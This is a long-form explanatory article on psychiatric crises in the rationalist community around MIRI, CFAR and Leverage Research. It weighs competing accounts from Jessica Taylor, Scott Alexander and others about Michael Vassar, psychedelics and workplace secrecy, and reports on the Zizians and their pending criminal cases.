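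By then she believed she was evil, might have started World War III, and was in a hell of her own creation. She lay motionless for days, afraid that moving would harm the people around her, and she seriously considered suicide. Her parents took her to an emergency room. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. Four years later she hadn't fully recovered. She says her friends didn't handle it perfectly but did better than most people would have.

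Taylor calls her delusion about hell a natural extension of the scenarios she had studied at work, though she also says the work didn't make a breakdown inevitable. The resemblance is good evidence that her job supplied much of the content of her fears, but weaker evidence that it made her ill, because delusions often draw on whatever is already on a person's mind. People still disagree about what caused her illness.

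Someone who was psychotic may also misremember what happened. In the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, one reader called Taylor an "unreliable narrator" because her first post had said little about the influence of Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become a critic of it. Taylor answered that she was unreliable in some ways and was trying to improve. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had made the most effective challenge to her first post. He later interviewed many of the people involved and wrote that everything she said in the second post about what had happened to her matched what he had found.

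Taylor, who had a crisis herself, knew of at least three others close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals, including at least one who had worked at MIRI for a significant time. In a later comment on *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, a CFAR leader recalled trying to keep track of bad mental health episodes across the rationalist community and find people who could help. The leader spent more than 200 hours on psychosis this way and mostly stopped around 2018. The comment doesn't give the number of people who were ill, but the hours spent suggest that such episodes weren't rare.

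### How Taylor compared MIRI and CFAR with Leverage

Taylor wanted to show that the same pattern had appeared in both organizations, rather than concentrate on which was worse. She also disliked making "cult" the main charge, partly because she thinks ordinary companies often damage their employees too.

Both had a plan for saving the world. Taylor says Soares often talked about working backward from a future in which AI was no longer a threat. In one example, an AI built for a single narrow task would design nanotechnology, and people would use it to create a digital copy of a human mind. A small group could then take over the world and keep it safe. Soares clarified that the group didn't have to be MIRI, and that this was only an example of a plan, not one he had settled on. Taylor added both points to her post.

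MIRI also had a rarity narrative. Its researchers hoped to develop a complete formal theory of values, decisions and self-improvement, which would help them build safe AI before the rest of the world combined built any other kind. Their leaders thought they probably had less than 20 years. Members explained how so few people could manage this by saying that MIRI was "actually trying" and others weren't. Several told Taylor that the world wouldn't really have had a chance without Yudkowsky.

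Taylor doesn't think people should avoid such beliefs altogether. She thinks somebody has to attempt hard things, and she considers her own work rare and important. But a group that thinks it is special may stop learning from outsiders, and its members may feel pressure to do, or pretend to do, things that are beyond them. She suggests reading a supposedly great thinker's sources to see how many of the ideas came from somewhere else.

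If MIRI's advantage was that its people were actually trying, it made sense for them to work on their own minds so they could try harder. Taylor once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon replied that some people did hope for this, but CFAR usually accepted people who didn't change.

Curzi had described people at Leverage debugging those they had power over. Taylor says that this also happened around MIRI and CFAR, and that Salamon, who led CFAR, did a lot of it. Taylor had also heard that CFAR's leaders mixed debugging with conversations about conflicts that could end in somebody leaving. It is hard to be open about your motives with someone who may be deciding whether you keep your job.

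Taylor thought Leverage had done better in one way, because people there could openly discuss the idea that one person might plant something harmful in another's mind. Around MIRI and CFAR, she says, others would call someone crazy for believing this might be possible. She thinks this isolated the people most troubled by such ideas and made their breakdowns worse. Later reports about Leverage make her view hard to accept, because people there talked about "intention objects" at great length, which led them to accuse one another of spreading them.

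Taylor also credited MIRI with putting less time pressure on its staff than Leverage did, even though MIRI's leaders expected AI soon. Her calendar was never absurdly full, and nobody pressed her to sign an agreement when she left.

### A MIRI colleague's reply

One of the most useful replies came from a colleague who asked people not to use their name. They were at MIRI from March 2015 to June 2017, almost exactly as long as Taylor, and they went through her claims one by one.

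| Taylor's claim | The colleague's reply |
| --- | --- |
| People in and around MIRI and CFAR had major mental health problems unusually often | Agreed, and believed they knew two of the first cases |
| MIRI's leaders came to expect AI much sooner and tried repeatedly to persuade others | Agreed, but thought the leaders were sincere and that the whole team needed to take the idea seriously |
| MIRI became secretive about research | Agreed in part, but didn't remember any rule against knowing roughly what others were doing |
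| MIRI had a rarity narrative, especially about Yudkowsky | Agreed about MIRI, and agreed with limits about Yudkowsky |
| The work made it harder to connect with people outside the community | Disagreed from their own experience, having stayed close to family and to friends from social dancing |
| CFAR had an atmosphere of psychological and spiritual development | Agreed completely, and said that CFAR went through a series of such enthusiasms |

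The colleague didn't think the rarity narrative was strange, because if MIRI's staff had believed another project was just as capable of making AI safe, they should have joined it. The staff used to joke about each researcher's "bus factor", meaning how far MIRI's chance of success would fall if a bus hit that person. Yudkowsky's was the highest, but most of the staff thought losing a couple of the other researchers together would be worse than losing him.

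They also explained the secrecy differently, remembering less concern about timelines than about the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, in which either company would immediately use any new advance. The accounts still conflict directly over whether researchers could ask about each other's work. MIRI's leaders may have given different people different instructions, or Taylor may have taken a caution as a ban, but outsiders can't tell without a written policy.

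Two people who were there for the same two years broadly agree that timelines shortened, secrecy grew and breakdowns were unusually common. They disagree much more about whether anybody did anything wrong. The colleague thought MIRI and CFAR had harmed people by accident, and pointed out that staff burned out and left quickly and often, especially at CFAR, which damaged the mission. The colleague believed Leverage's leaders had harmed people on purpose to keep control of them, which Leverage's defenders deny. The high turnover suggests that nobody at MIRI or CFAR planned the harm, but it doesn't excuse leaders who saw people burning out and carried on.

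The colleague thought that several of the breakdowns involved scrupulosity about AI safety, and that the total harm might have been greater than at Leverage. They wanted MIRI and CFAR to change staff incentives, and thought that adding a class on scrupulosity wouldn't be enough.

### PhoenixFriend's account of CFAR

PhoenixFriend described CFAR more harshly than Taylor did. The commenter claimed to be a CFAR employee writing anonymously to avoid retribution. Some readers assumed this meant a former employee, and one staff member suspected the writer of posing as a current employee to make the criticism more damaging. Salamon was fairly sure she knew who the writer was. She believed the writer was describing their own experience honestly, but thought many of the details were wrong.

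According to PhoenixFriend, junior staff could hardly avoid debugging sessions with Salamon and other leaders, while the leaders could easily avoid being debugged themselves. Salamon supposedly described what she did as "implanting an engine of desperation" in people. An employee who was at CFAR from 2016 to 2020 said that none of this resembled their experience. They could always decline, and had a deep conversation with Salamon perhaps once every four months. But they admitted that early on they had been too willing to defer to her, and might make big changes in direction at her suggestion without really understanding why.

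Salamon denied the quotation, though she had talked about getting in touch with "quiet desperation" and had led exercises in which people suddenly felt that everyone might die. But she confirmed part of the main charge, saying she could think of at least three people at CFAR who'd had a lot of debugging more or less forced on them, in ways that were "clearly not okay in hindsight". She said that standard ethical guidelines for therapists had long warned against this, and that she regretted it. She thought it had happened more in CFAR's early years and that most staff never experienced it.

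That would explain how several employees could honestly say they had seen hardly any forced debugging. CFAR never had more than about 11 staff at a time, so three people were a substantial number, but they could have worked there in different years. Salamon was the one doing the debugging, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

PhoenixFriend also said that CFAR required staff to take part in circling, a group exercise in which people share feelings and reactions they would normally keep to themselves. The person who ran the main workshops confirmed this. They had boycotted the sessions for several months after new employees joined without any preparation, and then heard that attendance was part of the job. Salamon regretted using circling at workshops on AI risk where some participants were hoping to be hired. She thought it can be very harmful for people to expose their feelings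 to someone they need to please.

Other claims found less support:

- **Psychosis.** PhoenixFriend counted at least four people who had worked "in some capacity" with MIRI or CFAR. The employee from 2016 to 2020 knew of no CFAR staff member who had ever had a psychotic episode. Both could be right, because CFAR used many volunteers and PhoenixFriend included MIRI.
- **Psychedelics.** PhoenixFriend said that their use was common among CFAR's leaders and spread by imitation. Several employees said that they had never seen this and that CFAR discouraged staff from discussing drugs with participants. One accepted that some staff had used them privately. A guest instructor from the early years thought PhoenixFriend was right.
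- **Storytelling as a weapon.** PhoenixFriend said that leaders cast people in roles from myths and fairy tales and used the stories to blame them. The workshop leader called this outright false. Salamon thought it was almost entirely false, but could remember at least one sincere conversation that came close.
- **Leverage's influence.** PhoenixFriend said that a CFAR technique called goal factoring came largely from Geoff Anders's Connection Theory. Anders did teach it at early workshops, but Salamon said that she had taught a version before he did, and two instructors saw little resemblance to charting.

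Salamon also agreed that people had felt pressure to defer to her, and explained how she had helped cause it. She would hide her own opinion, listen to how someone saw a problem, show them evidence against one of their assumptions, and repeat this with whatever they came up with next. Eventually they deferred to her, which she admitted was partly what she'd wanted. Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards* also quotes Salamon as saying that she had never told staff anything she believed was false, but had chosen what to tell them in a way that was "more manipulative than I let on", and had held back information to keep control of CFAR's plans.

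She called this a kind of corruption, which alarmed one of CFAR's board members. At the member's request, she clarified that nobody had stolen money and that she would guess CFAR was less corrupt than most nonprofits of its size and age.

### Was Leverage worse?

Salamon at first said that Taylor's post spoke for her. This upset several of her colleagues, who thought readers would conclude that CFAR had been as bad as Leverage. The employee from 2016 to 2020 wrote that Leverage had been "an order of magnitude" worse, then changed this to "substantially worse" because the number had no clear meaning. They still estimated that superiors at Leverage had spent at least ten times as many hours debugging their subordinates. But they thought the overall pressure might have been similar, because AI timelines made MIRI's story about itself more urgent than Leverage's.

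Another CFAR employee listed further differences. As far as they knew, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had ever slept with a subordinate. Staff didn't have to sign agreements not to criticize the organization, and criticized it often. CFAR had also worked hard to avoid harming people at its workshops, and trained its mentors to do the same. Salamon accepted most of this, but thought the employee was understating how many staff had been through harmful debugging and how bad it sometimes was. One early, peripheral staff member had left CFAR for a psychiatric hospital. Salamon thought that work stress was definitely involved, that the debugging and job trials plausibly were, and that the person also had an existing condition CFAR hadn't known about.

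When pressed to compare the organizations, Salamon imagined a random American watching the life of someone on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 or 2019, and then the life of someone at MIRI or CFAR. She thought the viewer would be at least ten times more horrified by Leverage. She guessed that debugging in CFAR's early years did about a tenth as much harm per person as it had in the worst parts of Leverage. These numbers are impressions, and she had never worked at Leverage. But she admitted serious faults at CFAR in the same discussion, and nearly everyone who knew both places and commented agreed that Leverage was worse.

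Aella, who had lived with Curzi for the four months before Curzi's essay came out, objected to making the comparison at all. She thought it trivialized what Curzi had gone through and drew attention away from Leverage just as people were starting to talk about it. She also thought Taylor had missed Curzi's point about the psychotic break, which was that people at Leverage had treated it as an achievement. Salamon later spoke to a couple of people who had been thinking of writing about Leverage but had been distracted by the argument over MIRI and CFAR.

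Taylor never claimed that MIRI was unusually bad. She wrote that she wasn't sorry to have gone there instead of to Google or a university, and didn't believe either would have been better for her intellectual well-being or her career. She knew someone who had risen high in Google's management and seemed to be in a worse state than she was. But a senior engineer from Google who joined the discussion said his job there had certainly traumatized him, though less than Taylor's and Curzi's experiences seemed to have traumatized them.

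## What caused the mental health crises around MIRI and CFAR?

Scott Alexander blamed most of the crises on one man's circle and on psychedelic drugs, while Jessica Taylor mainly blamed the ideas and secrecy she had encountered at work. Both thought there were too many cases to be a coincidence. But psychosis happens everywhere, so some people around MIRI and CFAR would probably have become psychotic whatever those organizations did.

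### How many cases would chance produce?

In pooled studies from many countries, the incidence of psychotic disorders is roughly 27 new cases a year per 100,000 people. Taylor's first post covers 2017 to 2019, so the expected number of cases is the size of the group multiplied by three years and by 27 in 100,000.

| People in the group | Expected cases in three years |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.08 |
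| 300 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 |

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor counted at least four people, including herself, who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. A fifth person, who had been to several CFAR events, became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. Four cases of psychosis would be about five times the expected number in a group of 1,000 and nearly 50 times in a group of 100. In the larger group, chance would produce that many cases only about 1% of the time.

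This comparison is weak, mostly because nobody knows how big the group was. Taylor included staff, people who had worked with MIRI briefly and others in the same social circle. If the group had 5,000 people, four cases would be expected by chance. She also started from the cases she knew about and defined the group around them, and communities where everyone stayed well are less likely to be written about. People go into psychiatric hospitals for depression and suicidal thoughts too, so four hospital stays needn't mean four cases of psychosis. Psychosis most often begins in young adults, who made up much of this community, so the expected numbers are probably higher than those in the table.

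In late 2025, the CFAR leader who had once tried to keep track of such episodes gave a longer list in a comment on *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, counting 11 cases of mania or psychosis in the wider Bay Area community. All 11 people held extremely false beliefs about their immediate surroundings for days or longer, and most of them went into hospital. The community had several thousand members, and the count seems to cover about ten years. Among 3,000 people, one would expect about eight cases by chance in that time. The leader expected to have forgotten some cases and never heard of others, so 11 is a minimum, but it isn't good evidence that psychosis was unusually common in the community as a whole.

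MIRI's own staff are easier to count. Taylor later wrote that she had heard of two other former MIRI employees who were psychotic between 2017 and 2021. Including Taylor, that makes three cases. If 100 people had ever worked there, the expected number for those five years would be 0.14. This is the best evidence that something needs explaining, though two of the three cases are second-hand.

Even this count depends on who is included. In *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, an EA Forum discussion from 2023, one commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. When someone quoted Taylor's cases, another commenter replied that these were former employees and that the distinction mattered. Taylor had already left when she broke down, so a count of current employees would exclude her.

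### Alexander's explanation

Alexander commented on Taylor's first post that she had left out important context. Michael Vassar, the former head of MIRI, thought it was corrupt, like most of society. According to Alexander, Vassar and his friends tried to "jailbreak" people from ordinary ways of thinking, through harsh conversations and sometimes a lot of psychedelics. Alexander thought this mixture of drugs and distrust had brought many people close to psychosis, which the group mostly saw as success, and had pushed a few into it. He also said the group discouraged them from getting treatment.

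He believed that most, and maybe all, of the people Taylor had counted had been involved with Vassar's circle or with the Zizians, a splinter group he considered an offshoot of it. He thought MIRI and CFAR were connected to the crises mainly because Vassar's circle recruited from the same social network. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. He also didn't think Vassar made anyone psychotic on purpose, and said that many people who worked with Vassar had stayed well.

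Readers found the comment persuasive. Taylor's post had a score above 200 before the comment appeared. By December the post had fallen to 61, and the comment was at 382. Yudkowsky and others said Taylor's omission was serious enough to be misleading. Few of the voters can have known what happened to her in 2017, so their votes mostly reflect how plausible the psychiatrist sounded.

Alexander soon amended the comment after talking to Vassar, who disagreed with him. They had agreed on a narrower claim, that there was a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist community. That part included many trans women, many mathematically minded people and some people Vassar had influenced, though Vassar himself may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, but Vassar denied this.

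After more research, Alexander weakened his claim further. He agreed that Vassar's ideas and psychedelics were "not the single unique cause" of Taylor's problems, though they may have contributed. He also said he knew nothing about the climate at MIRI, which is a large gap in his account because that climate was Taylor's main rival explanation.

### What people who had been psychotic said

Taylor answered him point by point in *Occupational Infohazards*. She had taken psychedelics, partly because of a hint from a friend who taught at CFAR events, before she talked with Vassar at length. She had also felt that people around her were acting harmfully before Vassar said anything about it, and was relieved to discuss it with him. She guessed, with great uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had.

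But she thought the situation mattered more than any individual. Her full list of influences has more than 20 names, including Carl Jung, Jesus and Alexander himself, whose novel *Unsong* has a depiction of hell that she found particularly disturbing. Because the list is so long, it is better evidence of what she was thinking about than of what made her ill.

Vassar played one direct part in her crisis. They spoke for less than an hour, and he suggested a medication for her sleep. She says it made the psychosis worse, though she calls his suggestion a reasonable guess. She also says her friends were in touch with him when they decided she needed a psychiatric hospital. That October he wrote to a friend to ask about her breakdown, adding, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." The message is good evidence that he didn't see her psychosis as a success. It also suggests that he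 knew of other breakdowns among people close to him, which is part of what Alexander claimed.

Alexander may have been partly right about treatment too. One commenter remembered people in Vassar's circle bringing up, for no apparent reason, how bad involuntary commitment is. Someone who heard this often would already distrust psychiatrists when they needed one.

Three other people who had been psychotic also commented.

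| Person | Drugs | Vassar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor | Took a psychedelic, then lost three nights of sleep | Talked with him a good deal, but considers him a small influence |
| A woman | Named her own "very casual drug use" as the main cause | Says that he told her off for it |
| A man who knew Vassar well | Refused psychedelics that Vassar had recommended | Says that Vassar had nothing to do with it |
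| A man who had seldom spoken to Vassar | Two people who looked into it found no sign of any | Wrote "Vassar is God" and "Vassar is the Devil" many times in a notebook |

These accounts give some support to Alexander's view of drugs but little to his view of Vassar. The last man's account comes closest to what Alexander described, but most of what he knew of Vassar came through other people. He said Vassar was only part of a much larger story, and that the consequences might have been less severe without his other troubles.

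People know what they took and whom they talked to, although they can't always tell what made them ill, and those who knew Vassar well may have wanted to be fair to a friend.

### Why Vassar's name kept coming up

If Vassar wasn't the main cause, his closeness to so many of the cases needs another explanation. He may have been drawn to people who were already at risk. A commenter on Taylor's first post recalled Vassar saying that he looked for people high in "psychoticism", the psychologist Hans Eysenck's term for a personality trait, not an illness, that includes impulsiveness and nonconformity. The commenter at first took the remark as a sign that Vassar was doing harm deliberately.

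Someone replied that everybody looks for people likely to understand them. Yudkowsky's admirers, for instance, had spent $28,000 on giving his Harry Potter novel to winners of mathematics contests. The commenter conceded that this was a fair point. Whatever Vassar's reasons, a man who seeks out such people may know more people who become psychotic, even if talking to him does no harm.

He may also have been nearby because he was willing to help. Another commenter, replying to *Occupational Infohazards*, pointed out that most people instinctively back away from a friend who is breaking down, because they could be blamed if it goes badly. Anyone who repeatedly steps in will probably end up associated with a disaster.

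Vassar's arguments may have hurt people in either case. A LessWrong user who had talked with him offered an ordinary explanation of how. According to the user, many rationalists believe they are good people because they work on AI safety or EA. Vassar argues persuasively that much of this work doesn't do what its proponents claim, and people who believe him may conclude that they are evil themselves. Several people who had been through these crises had called themselves evil. If the user is right, those who had taken on the most responsibility were in the most danger.

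This account also helps with a puzzle that Taylor had noticed. Rationalists had mocked the belief in contagious mental objects at Leverage, but now rationalists were claiming that Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them, or even by talking to somebody who then talked to them. Taylor argued that if conversation can do this, Leverage was studying something real, and if it can't, the case against Vassar fails. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". But an argument that your life's work is worthless can do a lot of damage without any contagious mental objects, even if you hear it second-hand.

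Some of the people who warned others about Vassar had reasons to dislike him. Around 2022, Anna Salamon apologized for her part in ostracizing him. She admitted that he had been criticizing her and her colleagues intensely, that she hadn't liked it, and that this had influenced what she said about him. Her apology is a reason to be careful about trusting what CFAR's leaders said about him at the time, though it doesn't show that he was harmless.

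### Psychedelics and lost sleep

The evidence about drugs is somewhat better, because it's easier to tell when someone took a drug than when an idea began to affect them. Of the 11 cases on the CFAR leader's list, five began with a psychedelic or cannabis, three didn't, and the leader was unsure about the other three. One of those three had spent several weeks on polyphasic sleep (several short sleeps instead of one long one) during an internship at Leverage. So six to eight cases followed drugs or an extreme sleep experiment, and three to five followed neither.

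To work out how much the drugs raised the risk, you would also need to know how many people took them and stayed well, and nobody counted those people. At least five of the 11 cases began in a week of drug use. To take an invented figure, if a typical member used cannabis or a psychedelic in one week out of five, chance alone would account for about two. But if half the community used cannabis every week, five would be unremarkable.

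Taylor's case fits a physical trigger well, since severe sleep loss can make healthy people hallucinate. But sleeplessness is also a common early sign of mania and psychosis, so she may have been losing sleep because she was already becoming ill.

She may have taken the drug for a similar reason, since she hoped it would help with her mental problems. Earlier that year she'd already had most of the after-effects people report from leaving cults. The drug and the lost sleep explain well why she broke down that particular week, but not why she was already in such a bad state.

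### The cause of a delusion and its content

Psychiatrists distinguish what a delusion is about from what brings it on. After radio and television spread, more patients believed that broadcasts were controlling them, whereas earlier patients had often blamed spirits or the devil. The new technology changed what people with psychosis feared, but that doesn't mean it caused their psychosis.

Taylor's delusion about hell resembled the AI scenarios she had studied at work, but the resemblance doesn't show that MIRI made her ill, just as the notebook doesn't show that Vassar made the notebook's owner ill.

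One commenter went further and doubted that even 5% of people who know about these scenarios come to fear that they will create hell themselves. That is surely right, but the scenarios could still cause this fear in some people, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

Taylor's better argument is about stress. She wrote that the main problem, more than the frightening ideas themselves, was being unable to talk about them most of the time while people gave her misleading reasons for keeping quiet. Long periods of fear and isolation are bad for people whatever they are afraid of, so this explanation doesn't depend on the resemblance between her work and her delusions. Her account is detailed, and Alexander admitted he couldn't contradict it. But one person's history isn't enough to separate the effect of the secrecy from everything else that happened to her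 in 2017.

### Who was vulnerable to begin with

Most people who worked at MIRI, talked to Vassar or took psychedelics never became psychotic, so none of these is enough to cause psychosis by itself. The CFAR leader thinks psychosis happens when someone who is already mentally vulnerable comes under heavy short-term strain, such as from a drug or a sudden change in their life. Clinicians often use a similar model. On this view, Alexander and Taylor could both be right about part of her case. Months of fear could have made her vulnerable, and the drug and sleepless nights could then have set off the break.

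The community may also have attracted people who were already vulnerable. A rationalist event organizer argued in the same discussion that this has to be the first explanation, because people who are willing to decide that there is no God, or that the world might end soon, are more likely to be unstable in other ways. The organizer was once alarmed by a participant who couldn't follow a simple physical instruction and didn't seem to realize it. The organizer later learned that this person had been in hospital with psychosis long before.

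Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* suggests another reason. Yudkowsky's Sequences implicitly promise that learning to think better can solve all of a person's problems, which is likely to appeal most to people with serious ones. Taylor suspected that MIRI also selected for people who were easily led, and doubted that it would have hired her if she had trusted her own judgment over an organization's. She also says that online self-tests suggest she has mild schizotypal traits, which can include unusual perceptions and beliefs. But she took the tests after her psychotic break, so they can't show what she was like before it.

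Adele Lopez, who began the 2025 discussion, accepted that selection was strong but didn't think it excused the community. Lopez argued that something triggers psychosis even in vulnerable people, and that rationalist ideas often seemed to be involved. Lopez suspected that drastic changes to a person's self-image were especially dangerous, and wanted people to learn to stay mentally stable before trying to change their minds about everything. A group that knows it attracts people prone to psychosis has more reason than most to warn them about drugs and lost sleep.

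Another participant described how the wish to save the world could contribute. One part of a person becomes obsessed with the size of the problem and takes over. The person neglects their health, friends and basic chores until their life starts to fall apart, which puts more strain on them. If this is right, heroic responsibility is an indirect cause of these crises, because it wears away the sleep, friendships and routines that would otherwise help keep a person well.

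The CFAR leader believed that before 2020, mental health was worse in group houses full of unemployed people at the edge of the community than among staff at its main organizations. This impression complicates any explanation based on work at MIRI. A job usually comes with regular tasks, visible results and colleagues who notice when someone starts acting strangely. Expensive Bay Area housing also made it hard to leave a bad house. Taylor's breakdown came after she had left MIRI, so both the job and the loss of its structure may have hurt her.

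### The argument in 2026

The dispute resumed on 21 April 2026, when a LessWrong user called plex published *Evil is bad, actually*. The post accuses Vassar of psychologically attacking people who oppose him, and alleges that he and an associate were responsible for at least three psychotic episodes, among other harms. Vassar had already denied Alexander's much milder accusations.

One of the three episodes was plex's own, in about 2017. plex believes it followed a dose of LSD that somebody gave them without their knowledge. If so, a drug was probably the immediate trigger in this case too. The episode may also be one of the 11 on the CFAR leader's list, or part of the cluster that Alexander and Vassar agreed about, so adding plex's cases to the earlier ones could count the same people twice.

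Several readers found the accusations too vague. One wanted to know what Vassar had actually done, not what this kind of behavior looks like in general. Another asked how much of the harm was his and how much was the associate's. Others objected that picking apart how victims describe what happened to them discourages other victims from speaking. plex wrote that many of the accusers sound unhinged because the people they accuse pressure them until they discredit themselves. That could happen, but this explanation makes the accusations very hard to test, because both clear and confused testimony would count as evidence for them.

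A commenter who had lived with the associate for a few months in 2024 agreed that the experience had been somewhat destabilizing. But the commenter wrote that it hadn't helped when other people described the associate as a dangerous cult leader who could distort reality, because then even silly jokes could stick in your head and drive you crazy. Taylor had suspected something similar about the man with the notebook. She reported that Salamon had once called Vassar "the devil", as an exaggeration, and thought this might have influenced what the man wrote.

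## Why did some small groups become harmful when most did not?

Ozy Brennan estimates that about half a dozen small rationalist groups have come to hold very strange beliefs. Some of these groups seem to have done no harm beyond that. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups for the Asterisk article on rationalist cults. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. The interviewees probably told Brennan things they would have kept from an outside reporter, but they were a small and overlapping circle.

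The article concentrates on Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians, three groups that went badly wrong. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival, and Brennan describes its leader as an alleged rapist. The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists whom police have linked to six violent deaths. Outsiders named them after their alleged leader, Jack "Ziz" LaSota.

Brennan compares these groups with Benton House, the first rationalist group house. One resident arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. On mornings when he was tired, he told himself that the future of the universe depended on him getting up and learning to program. This is a very strong form of heroic responsibility, and it seems to have done him good. The house helped him learn useful skills, and he became less depressed. The resident thinks nobody can live like that forever without burning out. He now works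 as a programmer and gives money to charities.

So a group can believe that the stakes are enormous without harming its members.

### What the harmful groups had in common

Some of the conditions Brennan identifies come from the wish to save the world. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon may see little point in being a nurse or a novelist, but many people don't have the skills to work on AI safety. Some of them attach themselves to any project that might help. If they think their depression is stopping them from preventing human extinction, they may agree to almost anything that promises to fix it.

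High stakes can also make any one person's sacrifices look small. The leader of Black Lotus persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any amount of their time and money would be worth spending on him.

An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that when every action has great meaning, small things seem very important and major events no longer stand out. A gunfight with the police can then feel about as serious as an argument over who washed the dishes.

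Other conditions, most obviously isolation, have little to do with saving the world. If a follower objected to something the leader of Black Lotus had done, the leader would ask several other followers what they thought, then send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. At Leverage, people became isolated more or less by accident, because the organization took care of their meals, transport and mail. Rationalists outside Leverage made this worse, because its staff had to keep defending their employer at parties and so went to fewer of them. Brennan advises people to stay friends with members of a troubled group without making them defend it.

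Money affects who can leave a group. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often after their families had cut them off. One person who knows many former members said that experiences of the same group can differ greatly, depending on whether people feel secure enough to push back or leave. Another interviewee thought that the early rationalists had helped struggling newcomers more, then "pulled the ladder up behind them" once they were settled. Brennan wasn't sure, because the community still supports many such people and had also failed some in its early days.

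Brennan also asked what people did all day. Members of the harmful groups described tense ten-hour conversations, for example about whether eating the last chip meant you intended to let your comrades down. People from groups like Benton House remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling thirty eggs in a wok.

The same difference appeared inside Leverage, where the team that started a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that spent their days debugging. It also appeared inside Black Lotus, where one member had been stuck in a dead-end job until the leader put him in charge of building the camp. He worked 16-hour days running a team of about a dozen people and found he was good at it.

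The comparison between Leverage's cryptocurrency team and its other teams is probably the most useful in the article, because they had the same leader and mission. But Leverage rarely fired anyone and moved people who were doing badly from team to team, so the cryptocurrency team may have done better partly because it kept the steadier people.

### The Zizians, from protest to prosecution

Jessica Taylor wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that the Zizians split from the community around CFAR because they thought it was corrupt. Taylor agreed, and tried to form her own separate group. In her view, the group around Ziz attracted unusually scrupulous people and did nothing to make their scrupulosity easier to bear. She associates two suicides with the group.

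In 2019 Ziz LaSota and some friends put on masks and handed out pamphlets criticizing MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR event held at a camp. The camp's administrators called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. Taylor had first heard that somebody close to CFAR made the call and said the protesters had a gun, which they didn't. A CFAR executive had called the police about the group before. The authorities allege that LaSota later faked her death to avoid the charges.

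WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, published in February 2026, covers the deaths that followed. Seven members were then in jail in three states, awaiting trial. The table adds later news about the Pennsylvania and Vermont cases.

| Date and place | What happened | Latest reported state of the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022, California | Attackers stabbed a landlord, who survived and shot a member of the group dead | Two members face charges over the attack, and the court has postponed their trial several times (February 2026) |
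| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Somebody shot a married couple dead at home | Prosecutors charged their daughter, a member, with murder (June 2026) |
| January 2025, California | Somebody killed the same landlord, the main witness to the 2022 attack | Another member is awaiting trial for the killing (February 2026) |
| January 2025, Vermont | A Border Patrol agent and a member died in a shooting at a traffic stop | The driver has pleaded not guilty to murdering the agent and could face the death penalty (September 2026) |

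The six deaths linked to the group include those of two members, one shot by the landlord and one by a border agent. Prosecutors accuse members of killing the other four people. In the latest report on each case, no court had convicted anyone of any of the killings.

The Pennsylvania prosecutor said that the daughter was "beyond any doubt" at least partly responsible and hadn't acted alone. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged there was no "smoking gun". In an open letter the year before, she had denied killing her parents and accused newspapers of lying about her and her friends.

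Investigators and the driver's lawyers describe the Vermont traffic stop differently. Investigators say that she drew a handgun and fired at the agent without warning, and that another agent then wounded her and killed her passenger, who was trying to draw a gun (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*). Her lawyers say that officers had followed the pair for days and forced them out of the car near the end of a 36-minute stop. In their motion, they mention shots by at least one agent but do not say who fired first. They also claim that agents were trying to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" although they knew the passenger, a German citizen, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*).

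Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that a September hearing in the case was the first in more than a year, and that the judge planned to supervise how prosecutors share their evidence.

None of the charges against LaSota in these reports is for a killing. In Maryland, she and two others face state charges involving guns, LSD and trespassing. She faces a separate federal charge of being an armed fugitive, which she says violates her constitutional right to bear arms. In November 2026 that case was still open, and she was going to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

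### Which of the Zizians' ideas came from the community?

Brennan believes that the Zizians' violence came directly from an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to make choices. MIRI also worked on decision theory, including how to respond to threats. Taylor had done some of that research, and when she was afraid that someone at MIRI might kill her, she found herself working through the game theory of giving in at gunpoint.

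The ordinary argument for refusing blackmail is that blackmailers have no reason to threaten you if they know you always fight. Suppose a blackmailer gains $10,000 if you pay and loses $5,000 if you fight. Threatening you is profitable on average only if the chance that you'll pay is more than one in three.

According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded from decision theory that you should always escalate when threatened. But escalating prevents threats only if the other person knows you'll do it and would back off because of it. A police officer who stops a car usually knows nothing about the driver's views on decision theory and will carry out the stop anyway. Fighting then doesn't prevent any threats and may get people killed.

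Brennan is very confident that this belief led to the violence, but calls their own claims about the group's inner workings speculative because there are no former members to interview. Prosecutors have not yet proved who did what, or why.

Brennan's best evidence is the case of the man accused of killing the landlord. He seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have controlled him by isolating him or depriving him of sleep. But Barmann reports that he had ties to the woman charged in Vermont, so he may have had friends who shared LaSota's ideas even if he knew LaSota only through her writing.

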